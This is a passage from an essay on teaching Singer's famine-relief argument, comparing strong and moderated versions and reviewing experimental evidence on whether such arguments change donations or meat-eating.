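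The other main defence is that students who reject utilitarianism can still take part. Chappell and Meissner tell essay writers that anyone who thinks non-utilitarians should reject one of Singer's premises must argue for that. A handout for MIT's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) describes Singer's principles as weaker and less controversial than the utilitarian one. This is a good reason to teach Singer's own premises carefully, but a weaker reason to favour the moderate principle over the strong one, because neither depends on utilitarianism.

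Teachers' accounts give mixed evidence on whether students dismiss the whole argument because of its extreme form. Clare Norris-Bell, who teaches English at a community college, describes her classes in *Students vs. Singer*, a post for The Life You Can Save, the charity Singer founded. She assigns his 1999 essay, in which he asks people to give away everything they would spend on luxuries. When she handed it out without an introduction, students accused Singer of trying to make people feel guilty, and some said that poor people should work harder. In a second post, she reports that some students thought a moral obligation meant somebody would force them to donate.

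These students dismissed the argument, but perhaps not because it asked for too much. Anyone who thinks poor people only need to work harder will also object to giving a tenth. Norris-Bell also found from their essays that some quieter students had agreed with Singer about the value of a life.

*Class Experiment on Helping the Poor*, written by someone who teaches Singer's 1972 essay at least once a year, reports almost the opposite reaction. Most students agree that they should give much more than they do, say that Singer exaggerates how much, and can't produce a decent objection. They moderate his conclusion without the teacher's help, though teaching the moderated argument may still help when students are inclined to reject the whole argument.

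### Misstating Singer, protecting students and recruiting them

One objection to teaching a moderated version is that students will leave with a false idea of what Singer thinks. For example, in *Moral Deliberation and Ad Hominem Fallacies*, Leibowitz uses the moderate principle in what he calls "Singer's Argument", with the conclusion that you ought to give 10 percent of your income to famine relief. He acknowledges in a footnote that this may not match the 1972 essay, which names no percentage.

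The argument is valid, and it would still be valid with 15 percent in place of 10. For the woman earning $40,000, the premise that she would sacrifice nothing morally significant is about equally plausible at both figures. A student who sees only Leibowitz's version could easily think that Singer derived the 10 percent figure from the pond example, or that he thinks giving 10 percent is enough.

A teacher can avoid this by saying whose conclusion she is presenting. The moderate principle itself is Singer's. Peter Murphy points out that *The Life You Can Save* rests on a third principle, that we must prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything "nearly as important". This requires less than the strong principle and more than the moderate one. Students who compare all three will understand Singer better than those who see only the most famous one.

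A more serious objection is that moderation protects students from a conclusion they ought to face. Ben asks for less because he thinks a larger request would raise less money. A teacher isn't raising money, and students don't have to give anything to pass the course, so a seminar seems the ideal place to consider whether we owe nearly everything. Chappell and Meissner themselves tell students not to get distracted by whether most of society would accept Singer's advice. They also ask students to imagine a wealthy friend who gives a little and would stop if he heard the argument. It might be wrong to tell him the argument even if it is sound.

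The best reply is that a teacher can start with the moderate principle and then move on to the more demanding one. Murphy covers both of Singer's principles, and hopes that his unit will lead students to take the more demanding principles more seriously than they otherwise would. Class notes from Pomona College also use both. One question in the notes is whether the pond case supports a principle strong enough to yield Singer's conclusions about famine relief, given that the rescuer risks nothing comparable to a child's life. Students need to know both principles to see the gap between the case and those conclusions. But this reply doesn't help a teacher who has only one hour for Singer and spends all of it on the argument for giving a tenth of one's income.

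The third objection is that the class becomes a recruiting meeting. Norris-Bell openly invites readers to share Singer's message and says she will help students who agree with him speak up. Encouraging shy students is fine, but a student who disagrees may wonder whether saying so will affect her grade. Moderation could make this problem worse, because a student who accepts the case for giving a tenth can sign the pledge that evening, while accepting the strong principle doesn't come with an organisation to join.

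Teachers can reply that a course on practical ethics has to discuss how students should live, and that giving students a strong argument is different from signing them up for the pledge. That difference depends on how the argument is taught. A teacher who asks what could justify the figure of a tenth, as Murphy does, gives students the means to reject it, while one who hands out pledge forms after a lecture on malaria does not.

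### "Does Singer give?"

Leibowitz finds that students who grasp the argument often want to know whether Singer himself gives to famine relief, and whether their teacher does. The standard answer is that this is an *ad hominem* fallacy, an attack on the speaker instead of the argument. Each premise is true or false whatever Singer does with his money. Leibowitz used to accept this answer, but now thinks the students have a point.

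Leibowitz compares the students to jurors who learn that a defence lawyer believes her own client is guilty. She may know something she hasn't told them, or may be better than they are at spotting a weak case. If Singer gave nothing, students might similarly suspect that he didn't believe his conclusion. But Leibowitz notes that the comparison is imperfect, because Singer has no secret evidence and anyone can check that the argument is valid. The comparison also implies that students should care more about what most moral philosophers do than about what Singer does, and Leibowitz suspects that they care more about Singer.

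A philosopher's own giving also bears on whether the pledge is too demanding. If he argues that a tenth is not too much to ask but doesn't give it, one explanation is that it is too much. His giving it would be evidence against a student's claim that it is impossible.

Leibowitz claims that students could sometimes ignore the argument without blame. Suppose Jane says she can prove that everyone must chop off a toe, but she still has all of hers. You might reasonably decline to study her proof, since she may be a clever debater who could talk you into losing a toe for nothing. Leibowitz thinks students could treat Singer the same way if he gave nothing, and they wouldn't be at fault for remaining ignorant of any duty to give.

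This seems too generous. Ignoring Jane puts nobody else at risk, but a person who ignores Singer may leave a child to die whom she could have saved. Students who have spent a week on his argument are also no longer ignorant of it in the relevant way. They could hear the same premises from someone who does give, and would then need a better excuse. In any case, as Leibowitz says, Singer gives a significant share of his income.

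Whether that answer satisfies students depends on which version they have read. In 1972 Singer was giving a tenth of his income. Students who have read Leibowitz's version will see that Singer, its supposed author, did what he asked. Those who have read the strong principle will see that he gave far less than he said people owed. By Leibowitz's reasoning, this is some evidence that the principle is too demanding, though weakness of will would explain it equally well. A lecturer who teaches the strong principle will probably have to admit that she also gives less than it requires. She could avoid that embarrassment by teaching the moderated version, but this is no reason to think that version is true.

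### Do arguments make people give?

No published experiment seems to have compared how much people give after reading Singer's strong principle with how much they give after reading a moderated version. Most of the experiments test whether a short argument for giving increases donations compared with no argument. They provide evidence on whether teaching Singer could change behaviour at all, but only indirect evidence on whether moderation helps.

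The early results were discouraging. Christopher McVey, then a doctoral student working with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, had some online participants read the true story of Mamtha, a ten-year-old girl whom a charity helped to free from slavery in a sand mine. Others read a numbered argument in Singer's style, both texts, or a passage from a school physics book. Each participant then had a 10 percent chance of winning $10 and could promise part of it to charity. According to *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (2022), Schwitzgebel's account of the work, people who read the physics passage or the argument alone promised about $4, and those who read the story promised about $1 more, with or without the argument.

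According to the argument, donating is a moral duty and it is "morally wrong not to do so". Some readers of Schwitzgebel's account suspected that the argument sounded like scolding. In the full set of four experiments in *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022), some other arguments did increase donations.

Schwitzgebel wondered whether he and his colleagues had written bad arguments, so he and the psychologist Fiery Cushman offered $1,000, half of it for charity, to whoever could write one that persuaded people to give more. Schwitzgebel reports that they tried 20 of about 100 entries on about 2,500 people, then tested the best five on about 335 people each, while 471 others read the physics passage. Participants again decided how much of a possible $10 to give. The average donations for the five arguments ranged from $3.32 to $3.98, compared with $2.58 for the physics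 passage.

Peter Singer and the philosopher Matthew Lindauer wrote the winning entry. They write that $25 can prevent a person from going blind from trachoma, ask how much readers would pay to save their own child's sight, and conclude only that it is good to support agencies that treat the disease. None of the five finalists names a share of income to give. Schwitzgebel called the entry a winner "by a nose" in the magazine Nautilus, and the differences among the five could easily be due to chance.

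People who read McVey's unsuccessful argument promised about $4, as much as those who read the winning entry, so the two experiments don't show that people resist an argument about duty and respond to a gentler one. The main difference was in the comparison groups, which gave about $4 in one experiment and $2.58 in the other, when many participants were short of money because of the pandemic. Grodeck and Schoenegger's experiments are better evidence because their texts differed only in the claim of obligation. Those experiments found no clear sign that people respond better to the gentler argument.

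Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, tested a longer version of the pond argument. Singer was one of the authors. They recruited 1,260 American adults and kept 975 after checking that people had paid attention. Everyone had a chance of winning $100 and could promise some of it to a leading poverty charity. The averages were:

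| What people read | Average promised out of $100 |
|---|---|
| No appeal | $35.66 |
| The argument | $41.83 |
| A photograph and short account of a girl called Aisha | $45.51 |
| Aisha, then the argument | $43.94 |
| The argument, then Aisha | $47.40 |

The argument raised donations by about $6, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of the photograph. The evidence for the argument's effect is not very strong, though. Lindauer and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, and reported a *p*-value of 0.036. An ordinary two-tailed test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, although a second test with fewer assumptions about the data gave a slightly stronger result. People who read the argument were no more likely than the others to say they had a moral responsibility to help poor children. They may have given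 more because the text made them think about poverty, without changing their view of what they owe.

The text ends by suggesting that we use "at least some of our extra money" to help. That suggestion is weaker than the moderate principle and much weaker than a pledge to give a tenth. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a mild conclusion can persuade people, but it did not compare that conclusion with a stronger one.

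Schwitzgebel and Cushman, with Kirstan Brodie and Jason Nemirow, later tested 90 of the contest entries on almost 9,000 new participants. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* reports that arguments did better if they mentioned children, described what a particular gift would do, or stressed that a large benefit costs little. The last feature is central to the moderate principle, which may count slightly in the principle's favour, but an argument that we owe everything can also stress how little a mosquito net costs.

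An earlier analysis in Schwitzgebel's *What types of argument convince people* (2024) looked at arguments that giving something is better than giving nothing, which are perhaps the closest to a moderated message. Readers of these arguments gave $3.56 on average, compared with $3.40 for readers of the others, a difference that could well be due to chance. Texts that raised and answered objections drew slightly smaller donations than texts that didn't. This is a reason not to judge teaching by donations, since a good teacher spends much of the hour on objections.

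All these experiments involve tiny sacrifices. A participant who promises $4 of a prize she has a one-in-ten chance of winning gives up 40 cents on average. A teacher named Doug raised this point in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post. He thinks it matters more whether people come to treat helping others as a lasting aim, which is close to what Noggle and Chappell want. Several of his students gave to charity after reading Singer, but those he followed up with had stopped once the semester ended. He suggests they may have realised that most people can't keep giving as much as the argument requires. If so, students taught a moderate version might keep giving for longer, but his students could also have stopped because they no longer had a weekly reminder.

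### What classes change

The best classroom evidence concerns meat. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students in four large courses into two groups. One read an essay by James Rachels arguing that it is wrong to eat meat, and the other read Singer's 1999 essay on giving. Students could also watch a video, and then discussed the reading with a teaching assistant for 50 minutes. Singer and Cokelet expected the group that read Rachels to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

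Schwitzgebel was wrong. In the questionnaire, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group. In 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, the share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group.

This is much better evidence than a promise of a few dollars, because students were spending their own money on ordinary meals. It shows that a single reading and discussion can change what some people do, at least for a few weeks, but not that the argument caused the change. Every teaching assistant who led the meat discussions was a vegetarian, and some told their students so. If Leibowitz is right about how much students care whether a speaker lives by her conclusion, the assistants' vegetarianism may have mattered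 as much as the essay.

*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* reports a follow-up by the same three authors with 730 students. This time everyone read Rachels, and half also watched a film with upsetting footage of factory farms. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 percent to 54 percent, and the film had no detectable effect on the increase. Because no group studied another topic, this is weaker evidence that the class caused the change, but it suggests that the film was not essential to it.

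Neither study tests a moderated conclusion. Rachels argues for giving up meat, and no students read an essay that argued for eating half as much. On average, students ate slightly less meat after hearing a case for giving it up, which could mean that a few stopped entirely or that many cut back a little. The receipts also don't show whether the students who read about charity donated any money.

*Class Experiment on Helping the Poor* describes the only classroom exercise covered here that tracked donations. Students received a sheet with pictures of starving children and contact details for charities. For a week, they were to look at it before every purchase and decide whether to donate the money instead. Over several years, 150 to 200 students received the sheet, and about half said they had carried it. They donated nothing. One student looked at the pictures, decided not to buy a $6 burrito,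 ate in the dining hall and kept the $6. There was no comparison group, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that students who accept a moderate conclusion will act on it.

Years of study may not do much more. Ethicists know these arguments best, but in a survey Schwitzgebel reports, they said they gave about as much to charity in 2008 as professors outside philosophy. Among those who gave anything, the average was 3.7 percent of income for ethicists, 3.6 percent for professors in other fields and 2.6 percent for other philosophers.

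To find out whether moderation helps, a university could assign some discussion groups the strong principle and others the case for a tenth, then check a year later who was still giving. If 5 percent of one group and 8 percent of the other were giving regularly, researchers would need about 1,050 students in each group, or 2,100 in total, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer's first study had 1,332. Researchers would also have to persuade students to share their donation records, because campus meal cards only record food purchases.
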